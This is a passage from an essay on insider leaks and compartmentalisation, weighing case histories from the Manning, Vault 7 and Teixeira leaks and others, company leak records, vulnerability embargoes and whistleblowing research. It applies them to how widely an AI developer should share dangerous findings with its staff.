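George Koval spied for the Soviet Union from inside Groves's compartmented project. Soviet military intelligence had trained him before the US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge. He later worked in Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. His job checking radiation levels took him into many buildings that other workers could not enter. The public learned about him only in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

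Some jobs require access to many compartments. Many Manhattan Project scientists were not allowed to know where the other sites were, but Wellerstein describes a physicist, Katharine Way, whose work took her to Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the reactors at Hanford. At an AI developer, people with similar access would include security staff and those who test many models. A company that relies on compartments has to watch these people more closely than most other staff.

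Los Alamos had at least four spies, while Oak Ridge, which employed many times as many people, had at least one. This difference is weak evidence for compartments, because the Soviet Union most wanted to know how to design the bomb, and its best sources would have been at Los Alamos under either policy. The count for Oak Ridge may also be too low, since Koval, the known spy there, remained unknown to the public for about 60 years.

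The existence of Los Alamos was much harder to hide. Wellerstein told the radio station WQXR that in March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper reporter collected rumours in Santa Fe about a secret town of scientists and worked out that Oppenheimer ran it. The rumours mentioned explosions and work on physics problems, but no one could have built a bomb from them.

### Robert Hanssen and trust at the FBI

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow over 22 years, until his arrest in February 2001. The attorney general asked William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, to lead a commission on the bureau's security. Webster told the Senate in *Reforming the FBI in the 21st Century* (2002) that Hanssen had handed over "vast quantities of national security information".

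Much of it came from Automated Case Support, a system the FBI had developed in 1995 to hold all its case files. The bureau could restrict a file to people who needed it, but Hanssen still browsed thousands of files he had no legitimate reason to see. He apparently did this without hacking the system or having administrator access, according to Route Fifty's *The trick to security* (2002).

He searched for Bill and Hillary Clinton more than 20 times and also looked up the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, Time reported. The Webster commission thought that auditors would probably have investigated if they had known about these searches. FBI technicians also found that he had tried to install password-breaking software. He said he was trying to connect a colour printer, and the bureau took no action, according to *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier* in the Deseret News.

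The commission blamed the FBI's culture. Agents saw internal security measures as bureaucratic and thought that investigating security problems would harm their careers, according to Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002). The commission recommended more lie-detector tests and tighter access to secret information, according to CBS News' *Report Criticizes FBI Security*. A separate official report in 2003 criticised the bureau for trusting its agents far too much.

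The FBI had assumed its agents were loyal and hadn't checked, which is the mistake Bunn and Sagan warn against. Supporters of broad disclosure recommend a different kind of trust, in which an organization tells its staff about a danger in the hope that they will help guard against it.

The FBI found it hard to change after Hanssen's arrest. Less than a year later, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officials often lifted restrictions on the same system because the restrictions slowed the investigation. They did so essentially without consulting the bureau's security branch, according to Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002). The officials had a good reason, since investigators had to connect information from many cases quickly, but they could have given those investigators wider access without relaxing the rules more generally.

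### Chelsea Manning and the diplomatic cables

Other agencies also shared more after the 2001 attacks, because inquiries had blamed them for withholding useful information from one another. The State Department put many of its cables, the confidential reports that embassies send home, into a database that hundreds of thousands of users of the military's Secret-level network could search.

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and a huge collection of military reports in 2010. An analyst in Baghdad may well need cables about Iraq and its neighbours, but she could also download cables from embassies all over the world.

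Manning could read those cables because the government let everyone on the network search them all, not because anyone had decided to share them with her. This was the simplest way to make sure that an analyst who needed a cable could find it. The government could have kept much of the benefit by letting analysts search an index and request the full text of anything outside their own region, but this would have been slower, and someone would have had to answer the requests.

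At her court martial, Manning said she had wanted to start a public debate about American foreign policy and the wars. Telling more soldiers about the cables would not have satisfied her, because she already knew what they contained and thought the public should know too. An employee of an AI developer might feel the same after reading an internal report on a dangerous model.

The State Department cut the military network off from the database after the leak. In October 2011, President Barack Obama ordered agencies to better protect and monitor their classified networks and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. He still wanted agencies to share information with each other, so he evidently saw weak safeguards as the main fault.

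### The theft of the CIA's hacking tools

The CIA theft known as Vault 7 more closely resembles a leak of dangerous security research from an AI developer, because the thief took tools for breaking into computers. WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had them. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), the theft was the largest data loss in the agency's history.

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed the tools, and its network was called DevLAN. The task force concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the CIA had not monitored what people did on DevLAN and could only make an educated guess.

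The unit had not put most of its sensitive cyber weapons in compartments. Staff shared administrator passwords, could connect portable drives without effective restrictions, and had indefinite access to old data. DevLAN still met all the agency's requirements at the time. The task force blamed a culture that had too often put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security. It also blamed the CIA for letting specialist units run their own systems outside the control of its main IT department.

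Programmers at technology companies who can read each other's code find mistakes and avoid doing the same work twice, and the CIA's programmers presumably found open access useful for the same reasons. The task force didn't estimate how much compartments would have slowed them down.

The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. If the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign government, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". So if an AI developer does not monitor who copies its exploits, never having detected a theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

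A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former programmer in the unit, in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge after a dispute with a colleague and with managers, during which the CIA took away some of his administrator privileges. Better management might have prevented the theft, but there is no sign that telling him more secrets would have made him less angry. Removing his privileges did not keep him out and may have made him angrier.

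The final versions of the tools were in a better-protected part of DevLAN called the Gold folder. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer, easier-to-use ones were available in Gold. If that is right, the thief took a vast amount of material from less protected parts of the network but did not get the most useful files. Better protection may not have been the only reason, because the folder was several terabytes in size, which made it harder to copy.

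The task force recommended extra protection for hacking tools and *zero-day exploits*, which attack flaws nobody has fixed. It wanted the CIA to separate "knowledge, tools, and people" and to enforce strict need-to-know access. It also criticised the unit for not preparing to limit the damage if its tools leaked. The report became public only in 2020, with heavy redactions (FCW, *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*, 2020).

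The CIA wanted the flaws in other people's software to stay open so that it could use them. An AI developer that finds a flaw can instead tell the people who maintain the software, as Anthropic does, and the exploit becomes much less dangerous once users install the fix. Until then, the developer has a collection of working exploits much like the CIA's, and the same reasons to keep it in compartments.

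### Jack Teixeira and the briefings for support staff

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, a unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He joined the Air Force in September 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance in June 2021. The access he was given to maintain a Top Secret network also let him read the intelligence on it.

According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believed Jack Teixeira had begun posting classified information as early as February 2022. He posted it on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, in a group that discussed wars and world affairs. At first he typed out paragraphs in his own words. He reportedly became afraid of being caught copying material at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. The photographs began to appear around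 January 2023, and some described troop locations in an ongoing war. FBI agents arrested him on 13 April 2023. He pleaded guilty the next year and received a 15-year prison sentence.

The wing had encouraged him and its other IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings, an effort managers called "know your why". They wanted technicians to understand the wing's mission and why it was important to keep the classified networks running. Feynman had explained the war work to his computing staff for much the same reason.

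The inspector general found the briefings improper because the technicians heard more highly classified information than they needed in order to understand the mission, and because the briefings made it unclear when anyone should question a technician's need to know. If managers have invited a technician to take an interest in intelligence, a colleague who sees him reading it may reasonably assume he is allowed to.

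Colleagues did notice what Teixeira was doing, and the inspector general described four occasions.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira was reading intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told his supervisor, but nobody recorded it |
| 15 September 2022 | He was reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop his research, but never checked what he had written or whether he shredded it |
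| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence |
| 30 January 2023 | He was reading intelligence again | Told senior members of the squadron, who discussed it and gave security officials a much milder version |

Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents but did not give them to the security officials. The inspector general found that three people deliberately failed to report what they knew, though they understood their duty to do so. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". If any of the three had come forward, the officials would probably have restricted the leaker's access and shortened the leak by several months. A full report in September 2022 could well have prevented all the photographs,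 which began about four months later.

One of the clearest warnings came at the October briefing, where Teixeira revealed how much he knew and leaders who were present asked him about it. Meetings where staff discuss a sensitive subject can therefore help colleagues spot someone who knows too much, but this is useful only if they report it to someone who will act.

Other failures had little to do with the briefings. At night, Teixeira was often one of three people in a building full of Top Secret material. They mainly watched the heating and air conditioning and answered the phones. Nobody monitored what they printed, and some of their tasks left them alone for hours. Investigators had also found negative information about Teixeira during his background check. It was not enough to deny him a clearance, but his unit never heard about it and so had less reason to take his later behaviour seriously.

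Many people in the wing thought that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on the network. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force later called clearance and need-to-know "two fundamentally distinct concepts". Part of the confusion came from a 1995 executive order that required the holder of a secret to decide whether someone else needed it. That works when one officer hands another a folder, but on a shared network people can open files without asking anyone. The inspector general argued that the rule should also forbid people to acquire information their duties don't require, and found that only some security standards did.

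The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The inspector general called Teixeira's own actions the primary cause and listed the briefings and the unreported incidents as direct contributing factors. The evidence about the unreported incidents is stronger, because the inspector general could say what security officials would probably have done with the information. The effect of the briefings is harder to judge, because Teixeira could read the network anyway and might have been just as interested in intelligence if nobody had encouraged him.

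Even so, the case is a serious problem for the idea that trusted staff will be more careful. The wing told its support staff why their work was important, and one of them leaked for over a year. The other technicians who attended may have become more conscientious, but one person is enough to cause a leak. Telling the technicians about the mission in general terms would have given them most of the motivation with much less of the risk.

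### Whether too much secrecy makes people careless

Justice Stewart and Senator Moynihan's commission both argued that excessive secrecy makes people disregard the rules, and parts of these cases support that view. Feynman's memoir describes many silly security measures. A censor removed a shopping list from his wife's letter because it looked like a code, while workmen walked in and out through a hole they had cut in the fence. After the war, an official got tired of repeated trips to the guarded document library and had every document copied for his own filing cabinets. All nine cabinets had the same combination, based on a mathematical constant, and Feynman guessed it.

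In more recent cases, FBI agents treated security as paperwork, and officials dropped restrictions when they needed to work fast. In the Air Force wing, guidance on how to report incidents was inconsistent and spread over many regulations, and some people thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Of the 199 wing members who gave inspectors feedback, 80 per cent thought the security training was ineffective. The fear that security officials would overreact is especially important, because people who expect the security office to ruin a colleague's career over a sticky note may decide not to mention the note.

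These examples support workable rules and proportionate responses from the security office. Like Stewart's argument, though, they give no reason to tell more staff about each dangerous finding. The library official already had access to the secrets he copied, and Hanssen got into files that the FBI could have closed to him. Members of the wing wanted more practical training and group discussion of security, including exercises. The CIA's unit had too few restrictions on its tools.

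The inquiries into Hanssen, Vault 7 and Teixeira all recommended or endorsed tighter limits on access. We should expect some such recommendations even if tighter limits don't reduce leaks, because a government that has just lost secrets will rarely conclude that it should have shared them more widely. The detailed findings are more persuasive because they describe particular people who read or copied material they didn't need for their work. In each case, a narrower rule, properly enforced, would have made this harder.

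### Being told a fact and being able to take the files

A developer can decide whom to tell about a finding separately from whom to give *bulk access* to documents, but arguments about whom to tell often combine the two. An employee who hears a fact at a meeting can repeat it, while one with bulk access can open and copy a large collection of documents, including many that nobody meant them to read. Most of the material in the Manning and Vault 7 leaks came from bulk access, as did Teixeira's documents and much of what Hanssen took. Fuchs, however, understood the physics and could have explained a lot of it without documents.

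Suppose a hundred engineers at a developer work on 1,000 exploits. A thief among them could take all 1,000 if every engineer can open everything, but only 20 if each engineer can open only the 20 they are working on. Restricting access this way reduces the damage by 98 per cent, even if the engineers are no more loyal than before. With tiered disclosure, all hundred can still learn how many exploits there are and how soon the company expects fixes.

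Documents are also more convincing than talk. Teixeira's rewritten paragraphs seem to have attracted no official attention for almost a year, whereas the FBI arrested him about three months after he started posting photographs. A reporter who hears about a dangerous model from one employee will usually want evidence. A spoken briefing therefore carries less risk of publicity than a circulated report. The difference is smaller for espionage, because a foreign intelligence service can question its source again and doesn't need to convince readers.

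The distinction matters least for short algorithmic insights, which people can pass on in conversation, and most for a model file, which nobody can memorise.

A developer that practises tiered disclosure could therefore tell all its staff about the finding at a meeting without handing out documents. It would also have to say clearly that hearing about it doesn't give anyone permission to look up the details. The Air Force wing left its technicians and their supervisors unsure about this, and colleagues who saw Teixeira reading intelligence unrelated to his work didn't report it outside the unit.

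## Case histories from technology companies and software vulnerabilities

Technology companies differ a lot in how much they tell their staff. Google and Meta became known for meetings where any employee could question the chief executive, and Netflix shares business figures widely with staff. Apple tells most employees only about the products they work on. All four have had leaks, though mostly of product plans, figures and executives' remarks. These leaks can help explain why staff talk to outsiders, but they provide little evidence about who would pass on a working exploit.

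### Google's all-staff meetings

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started all-staff meetings known as TGIF in 1999, when the company fitted into one room, according to Slashdot's *Google Cancels Weekly All-Hands Meetings Amid Growing Workplace Tensions*. Employees voted on questions and put them directly to executives.

In 2018, the press reported that Google was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage as part of Project Maven. The story came out soon after word of the contract spread on an internal mailing list. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

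The other project, Dragonfly, was a censored search engine for China. Google reportedly told only a few hundred of its 88,000 staff, who kept it out of the press for more than a year before someone leaked it in August 2018. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to judge the ethics of their work. When executives discussed Dragonfly at an all-staff meeting that month, someone relayed their remarks to a reporter while they were still speaking.

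The Dragonfly case offers evidence for both sides. Restricting knowledge of the project didn't prevent a leak, and staff came to resent the secrecy itself. But the small group that knew about the project kept it secret for over a year, whereas remarks from the all-staff meeting leaked in under an hour. The comparison is a little unfair, because by then the project was public and reporters were asking about it.

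In November 2019, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the company's all-staff meetings to one a month and limited them to "product and business strategy", NDTV reported. He gave three reasons in an email that also leaked, according to Fox Business' *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*. One was what he called a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside the company after every meeting.

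Google had held the meetings for 20 years, so openness alone doesn't explain why leaks had become such a problem. 9to5Google (2019) reported that recordings had emerged after meetings on very contentious topics, which suggests that the disputes contributed to the leaks. But Google had also grown to about 100,000 employees, according to a Wired essay relayed by MacSurfer. A larger audience would produce more leaks even if employees were no angrier than before.

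### Meta's question sessions

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in January 2025, "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?", according to audio that 404 Media obtained. Because of leaks, Meta had already hidden the vote counts that employees used to see on each question for the session and switched off comments, 9to5Mac reported. Zuckerberg said he would cover the main themes and avoid subjects that were "value-destroying" for him to talk about, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta issues warning after Zuckerberg complains ‘everything’ he says gets leaked*.

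Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, then warned staff that the company had recently dismissed people for leaking information and taking sensitive documents, The Independent reported. Somebody leaked the warning too (Fortune, 2025). About a month later, Meta said it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for leaking.

More than 70,000 employees attended the January meeting, according to The Daily Beast. If only one in 10,000 of them was willing to pass on what they heard, that would still be about seven people.

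The meeting also came during a bitter dispute over Meta's decisions to end its diversity programmes, loosen its rules on hate speech and lay off people it considered low performers. Staff who objected had a reason to talk to reporters, but remarks by a famous chief executive to 70,000 people would probably have leaked anyway.

### Apple and Netflix

Apple employees generally learn about an unreleased product only when the company adds them to the list of people who may discuss it, much like OpenAI's information tents. This hasn't stopped leaks. In a 2018 memo that leaked to Bloomberg, Apple told staff that it had caught 29 leakers the previous year and that the authorities had arrested 12 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Apple had caught and dismissed the employee responsible for a recent leak from an internal meeting about software plans, according to the text of the memo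 published by MacTrast.

The 29 leakers included contractors and people at suppliers, according to Engadget's *Leaked Apple memo reveals 12 people were arrested for leaking last year* (2018). Most public Apple leaks come from the supply chain rather than headquarters, according to BGR's *Leaked Anti-Leaking Memo Says Apple Had 12 Employees Arrested Last Year*. Factory workers have to see the parts they make, so even a strict need-to-know rule leaves many people able to leak. Warren Braunig, a trade secrets lawyer, doubted that the arrests were for talking to reporters. In comments relayed by MacDailyNews (2018), he said the memo had mixed up leaking with crimes such as hacking and stealing secrets for a competitor.

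Apple blamed these leaks on flattery, warning employees that a journalist or blogger who approached them was manipulating them. Many people want to know about the next iPhone, and some employees and suppliers evidently enjoy sharing what they know. There is no sign that a dispute over Apple's conduct caused the leaks.

Netflix gives staff figures that most companies restrict. Its co-founder Reed Hastings wrote in 2020 that about 700 managers saw the quarterly results before the quarter had closed, and that nobody had ever leaked them. A year later, US regulators charged former Netflix engineers and their associates with making more than $3 million by trading on confidential subscriber numbers between 2016 and 2019. Hastings presumably did not know about these leaks. Leaks to traders are harder to notice than leaks to reporters because they don't produce a news story and the people involved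 try to hide them.

In October 2021, Netflix dismissed an employee for leaking figures that included the cost of a special by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Some staff considered the special hostile to transgender people and were planning a walkout. The company suggested that the employee had acted out of disappointment and hurt, but the former employee denied leaking anything. If Netflix was right, wide access made the leak possible and the dispute motivated it, whereas the insider traders, who had similar access, were motivated by money.

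### Why four companies cannot settle it

Broad disclosure at Google, Meta and Netflix gave more employees information they could leak, and disputes over the companies' conduct gave some of them a reason to do so. The disputes seem to explain the timing of the leaks to the press better than openness does, because all three companies had been open for years before the disputes began.

It's much less clear that more openness would have prevented the disputes. Google might have avoided some resentment by telling all its staff at the start about Dragonfly, its censored search engine project. But many employees objected to the project itself and would have objected however they heard about it. Early disclosure could have just started the argument and the leaks a year sooner.

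The numbers of leakers that Apple and Meta caught are of little use. Apple caught 29 over a year, including people outside the company, while Meta caught about 20 in one investigation of its staff. Neither company knows how many it missed. Google and Meta became less open partly because of leaks, but neither has published figures showing whether leaks then fell.

Four companies are too few to show whether openness affects leaks, even with accurate leak counts. If it had no effect, the two most open companies would have the two highest leak rates by chance one time in six. A useful study would need many more companies, including open ones without serious disputes and closed ones that had them.

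### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

When researchers find a software flaw, they often share it under *embargo*, an agreement that a chosen group will prepare fixes and keep the flaw secret until a set date. These findings are dangerous because anyone who learns the details early can attack unprotected computers. The recipients need the information for their work, so embargoes provide evidence about how well large groups keep secrets, but not about whether a company should tell staff who don't need to know.

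Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in most modern processors that could let a program read passwords and other data it should not have had access to. Google's researchers told the chipmakers in June 2017, according to a forum post on TechPowerUp, and the companies involved planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. Google published six days early. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) attributes the early release to public reports and growing speculation, which had increased the risk of an attack.

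The secret seems to have leaked through the repair work. Linux developers make their changes in public, and these were the biggest clues, according to Willison (2018). One observer thought a change looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Just after Christmas, a developer at the chipmaker AMD submitted a Linux change that came very close to revealing the flaw, according to an Ars Technica article quoted on TechPowerUp. All About Circuits reported that some companies were still testing their fixes when the news broke, because they had expected to have until 9 January.

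Even so, people at many competing companies had kept an extremely valuable secret for about seven months, which supports the view that large groups can keep secrets. They had strong reasons to do so, since an early announcement would have endangered their own customers. They also agreed that the information should be published and disputed only the timing. This does not rule out a leak to an intelligence service, which would also have had strong reasons to keep the secret.

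### The 14-day limit on linux-distros

Openwall, a computer security project, runs *linux-distros*, a private mailing list that warns the makers of different versions of Linux about flaws. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, an embargo may last at most 14 days, and preferably less than seven. Members may tell only colleagues needed to fix the flaw or, in rare cases, to protect essential systems, and those colleagues must accept the same terms. A member who causes a leak must report it urgently, investigate it and tell the list how far the information went.

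In *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*, the list's administrator, Solar Designer (2012), argued for even shorter embargoes. He reasoned that a shorter wait leaves less time for someone to leak the flaw, for an outsider to discover it independently, or for a company to release its fix early by mistake. Users also get fixes sooner, and members have fewer secrets to keep track of at once. If leak risk is estimated by simply multiplying people by days, telling 100 people for 14 days carries about the same risk as telling 16 people for 90 days.

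The 14-day limit also reduces what a thief can gain. When openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux, applied to join, Obenour, in *linux-distros membership application of openEuler*, accepted that leaks were a valid concern but thought the 14-day maximum was the best defence because it leaves the information with no long-term value to an attacker. Meissner (2011), in *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists*, reported that the moderator of an earlier list, vendor-sec, had discovered a break-in that someone had probably used to read the list's email. After he warned the members, the intruder came back and wrecked the machine.

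*linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) quotes Johannes Segitz of the Linux company SUSE, who complained that people got round the list's 14-day limit by sharing flaws elsewhere first and telling the list only when the problem was nearly solved and widely known. If he is right, the limit moves some of the secret-keeping to places where nobody counts the recipients. In the same discussion, Solar Designer accepted that 14 days might not be enough for processor flaws like Spectre, and was glad that almost none had come to the list.

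AI has made embargoes harder to keep. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that a flood of reports was causing more accidental breaches, and that developers under pressure were asking public AI services to help fix flaws that were still secret. He considered publishing some reports immediately, since other people might find the same flaws with the same AI model. Some colleagues preferred to keep the embargoes, partly because new data seemed to take about six months to reach a public model, longer than his projects' 90-day maximum embargo.

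### Microsoft's partner programme

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given selected security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes, so that their products can block attacks. According to SecurityWeek, it ran for nearly four years without a known leak.

In May 2011, researcher Luigi Auriemma discovered a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Microsoft heard about it that August and released a fix on 13 March 2012. Two days later, it learned that code for crashing unpatched computers was public. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match what Microsoft had sent its partners. SecurityWeek reported that Auriemma recognised his own work in the code, which also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. According to Wee (2012) in *MAPP Update*, Microsoft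 removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft didn't explain why the company had passed the material on.

The second case is less certain. In 2025, hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said Microsoft had notified partners of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to build the exploits, Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770*, Microsoft saw attempts to use the flaws as early as 7 July, the day before it released its first fixes, and attributed the attempts to Chinese groups, two of them working for the state.

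Claims Journal (2025) reported that it was unclear how the hackers had learned of the flaws. The timing looks suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, so other people knew there was something to look for.

Microsoft nevertheless tightened the programme. It stopped giving exploit code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the authorities, and said it would send them a general description at the same time as the fix. It has since loosened the rules slightly and now gives these partners general information six hours before a fix, but still no exploit code. Other partners can earn access 24 hours or five days ahead. This tiered disclosure depends on both a partner's record and the laws it has to obey.

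There is no evidence that a dispute over Microsoft's conduct caused either incident. If the partner programme was the source in 2025, sharing the details made the leak possible. More goodwill towards Microsoft might not have prevented it, because a company that trusts Microsoft may still be legally required to report a flaw to its government.

### Counting leaks from embargoes

For each embargo, an organiser can record how many people received the secret, when they received it, when the embargo was due to end and when the secret actually became public. Companies rarely have any of this information for a remark at a staff meeting. Embargoes are also frequent and follow similar rules, so researchers can include the secrets that people kept as well as those that got out.

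Openwall has published the dates for 139 embargoes that began between January and October 2026. The median embargo lasted just under a week, and at least five ended roughly a day or more before the first planned date.

| Subject of the report | Planned embargo | Actual embargo | Known reason for the early end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (a flaw called Dirty Frag) | 5 days | 4 hours | An outsider published details |
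| Linux (a flaw in a permission check) | About 5 days | 3 hours | None given |
| uutils coreutils, a set of basic commands | 1 week | 1 day | The flaw was already public |
| PHP, a programming language for websites | 3 days | 2 days | None given |
| Website security certificates from eMudhra | 14 days | 20 hours | None given |

These records allow an estimate of the leak rate per person. The 139 embargoes lasted about 1,200 days in total, or 3.3 years. If 100 people knew each secret, which is an invented figure, the total would be 330 person-years of secrecy. Five leaks would then mean a rate of about 1.5 per cent per person per year. Using the real number of recipients would make the estimate much better.

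Even that estimate would overstate the leaks that became public, because an embargo can end early without a recipient having talked. In May 2026, the researcher who found Dirty Frag sent the details to the list on the same day that an unrelated person published one of its flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* reported that this person said he had worked it out from public changes to the Linux code, although it looked like a leak. Quiet leaks to attackers bias the estimate downward, since the embargo may still end on time.

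The recipients are also mostly security professionals who have work to do on the flaw and must keep it secret only briefly, and few have a grievance against the person who reported it. An AI developer's whole staff would be much more varied, so a low leak rate on linux-distros wouldn't show that the developer could safely tell everyone about an exploit.

Openwall runs a second list, called distros, with different members and the same rules. Researchers could compare how often embargoes end early on the two lists, which would test the effect of the number of people told more directly than comparing Apple with Google. They would have to allow for the different kinds of flaw reported to each list. They would also need many years of records, because only about five embargoes ended early in ten months.

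## Research and law on whistleblowing

Whistleblowers usually think their employer has done something wrong or dangerous, unlike most people who keep software flaws secret under an embargo. Supporters of broad internal disclosure expect whistleblowers to go to outsiders only when nobody inside will listen. The research partly supports this, but most of it is about whether managers listen to their staff, not how much managers tell them.

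### Most whistleblowers start inside

Janet Near, a management professor at Indiana University, reviewed 30 years of whistleblowing with two colleagues. She told Paton (2009), in *Understanding whistle-blowers*, that most whistleblowers report to their own hierarchy first and that 80 per cent of them go no further.

Employees who stop complaining aren't necessarily satisfied. *A Word to the Wise* (Miceli, Near and Dworkin) reports that most employees who think they have seen wrongdoing do nothing about it, often because they believe nothing can or will change. *How Much You See Is How You Respond* (Kaptein, 2020) notes that this was the most common reason people on one US military base gave for keeping quiet, followed by fear of reprisal. Employees who expect managers to ignore them seem to stay silent more often than they take their concerns outside the organization. An AI developer whose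 staff had given up complaining might therefore have few leaks despite a serious safety problem.

Miceli and colleagues report strong evidence that the threat of retaliation fails to deter many whistleblowers and drives some of them to the media or other outsiders. They give the example of Jeffrey Wigand, the tobacco industry whistleblower. Written rules may matter less than how managers behave. *Predictors of external whistleblowing* (Sims and Keenan, 1998) found that whistleblowing to outsiders was related to supervisors' support and informal policies, but not significantly to formal policies.

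Many studies in this field ask people what they would do about hypothetical wrongdoing. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they had done so. Surveys of intentions may therefore exaggerate how much a better workplace would change behaviour. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, criticised researchers for repeating this concern but hardly testing it since 2005.

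### Visible wrongdoing and open discussion

Muel Kaptein, a professor of business ethics in Rotterdam, has come closest to separating what employees know from whether they can talk about it. His working paper *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing* (2009), published in a journal in 2011, uses a 2008 survey of 5,065 Americans at organisations with at least 200 staff. Respondents rated their workplace's culture and said how they would respond to wrongdoing. One option was "Notify someone outside the organization", which could mean a regulator or a reporter.

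The table shows how several parts of workplace culture relate to the intention to report outside the organization. A negative number means that people who rated their workplace higher on that part were less inclined to report outside.

| Part of the culture | What it means | On its own | Allowing for the other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People who could act on wrongdoing can see it | −0.13 | +0.11 |
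| Discussability | Staff can talk about ethical problems | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Sanctionability | The organisation punishes wrongdoing and learns from it | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Senior managers' example | Senior managers follow the rules themselves | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Employees in more transparent workplaces are less inclined to report wrongdoing externally because these workplaces also tend to be ones where staff can speak freely and managers punish wrongdoing. If two workplaces were equal in those respects, employees in the more transparent one would be slightly more inclined to report externally. Kaptein had predicted this, reasoning that when everyone can see the wrongdoing, employees assume management already knows and see little point in reporting it internally.

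This supports the idea that informing employees and then ignoring them encourages leaks, but the effect is small: about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for a typical difference in transparency. All the parts of culture together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in employees' intention to report outside the organisation. The parts were also so closely correlated that the analysis may not have separated their effects properly. If transparency, discussability and sanctionability all improved by a typical amount, the model would predict almost no change in that intention.

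Kaptein's 2020 study gives less support to the idea that listening to employees is enough to keep them from reporting outside the company. He surveyed about 3,000 American employees on how often they had seen each of 37 kinds of wrongdoing in the past year, such as theft or misleading invoices, and whether management would act on a report, keep it confidential and protect the person who made it. Employees who had seen more wrongdoing were much more inclined to report externally, with a correlation of 0.44. Those who expected management's support were much more willing to report internally, but hardly less willing to report externally. Among employees who had seen a lot of wrongdoing, those who expected support were more inclined to report externally.

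There are two reasons not to rely on this correlation too much. People who see more wrongdoing may work for worse companies, rather than for companies that tell them more. Some respondents may also have given high answers to everything. Kaptein removed people who gave the same answer to all 37 questions, but kept those whose answer was at either end of the scale, so someone who quickly ticked the highest box throughout could have stayed in and inflated the correlation.

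Both surveys measured intentions at a single point in time, so they can't show that openness or management's support causes anyone to take a concern outside the organization or keep it inside.

### Being informed and being heard

A dangerous finding gives staff something to blow the whistle about only if they think the company is handling the danger badly, because a model may be able to write exploits without anyone having done anything wrong.

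Telling staff about a danger and then ignoring their objections may lead to more leaks than not telling them. Suppose two engineers learn that a model has failed a safety test, and both object to releasing it. The first engineer's manager explains what the company will fix and delays the release. The second gets no answer, and the release goes ahead. Both know about the failure, but the second has a much better reason to contact a regulator or a reporter. A third engineer, who never heard about the test, can't disclose the result.

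A company that informs more people also has more objections to answer. Suppose that 5 per cent of informed staff complain internally and that one in five of them then goes outside the company, as Near's figure suggests. The expected number going outside is then 0.5 if fifty people know and ten if a thousand know. To bring the number back down to 0.5 with a thousand people informed, the company would have to handle complaints well enough that only one complainant in a hundred went outside.

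Satisfying the fifty complainants may be less difficult than it sounds, because they could all have the same objection. A single decision might then satisfy nearly all of them or anger them all. This is probably the best reason to think a responsive company could tell many people without a proportional increase in leaks, but it depends on the company's response to the danger rather than the number of people told.

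Companies can also listen to complaints about a finding without telling all staff about it. The employee who complains already knows about the finding, so the company has to share the complaint only with the people who will investigate it and decide how to respond.

### Hotline records from a thousand companies

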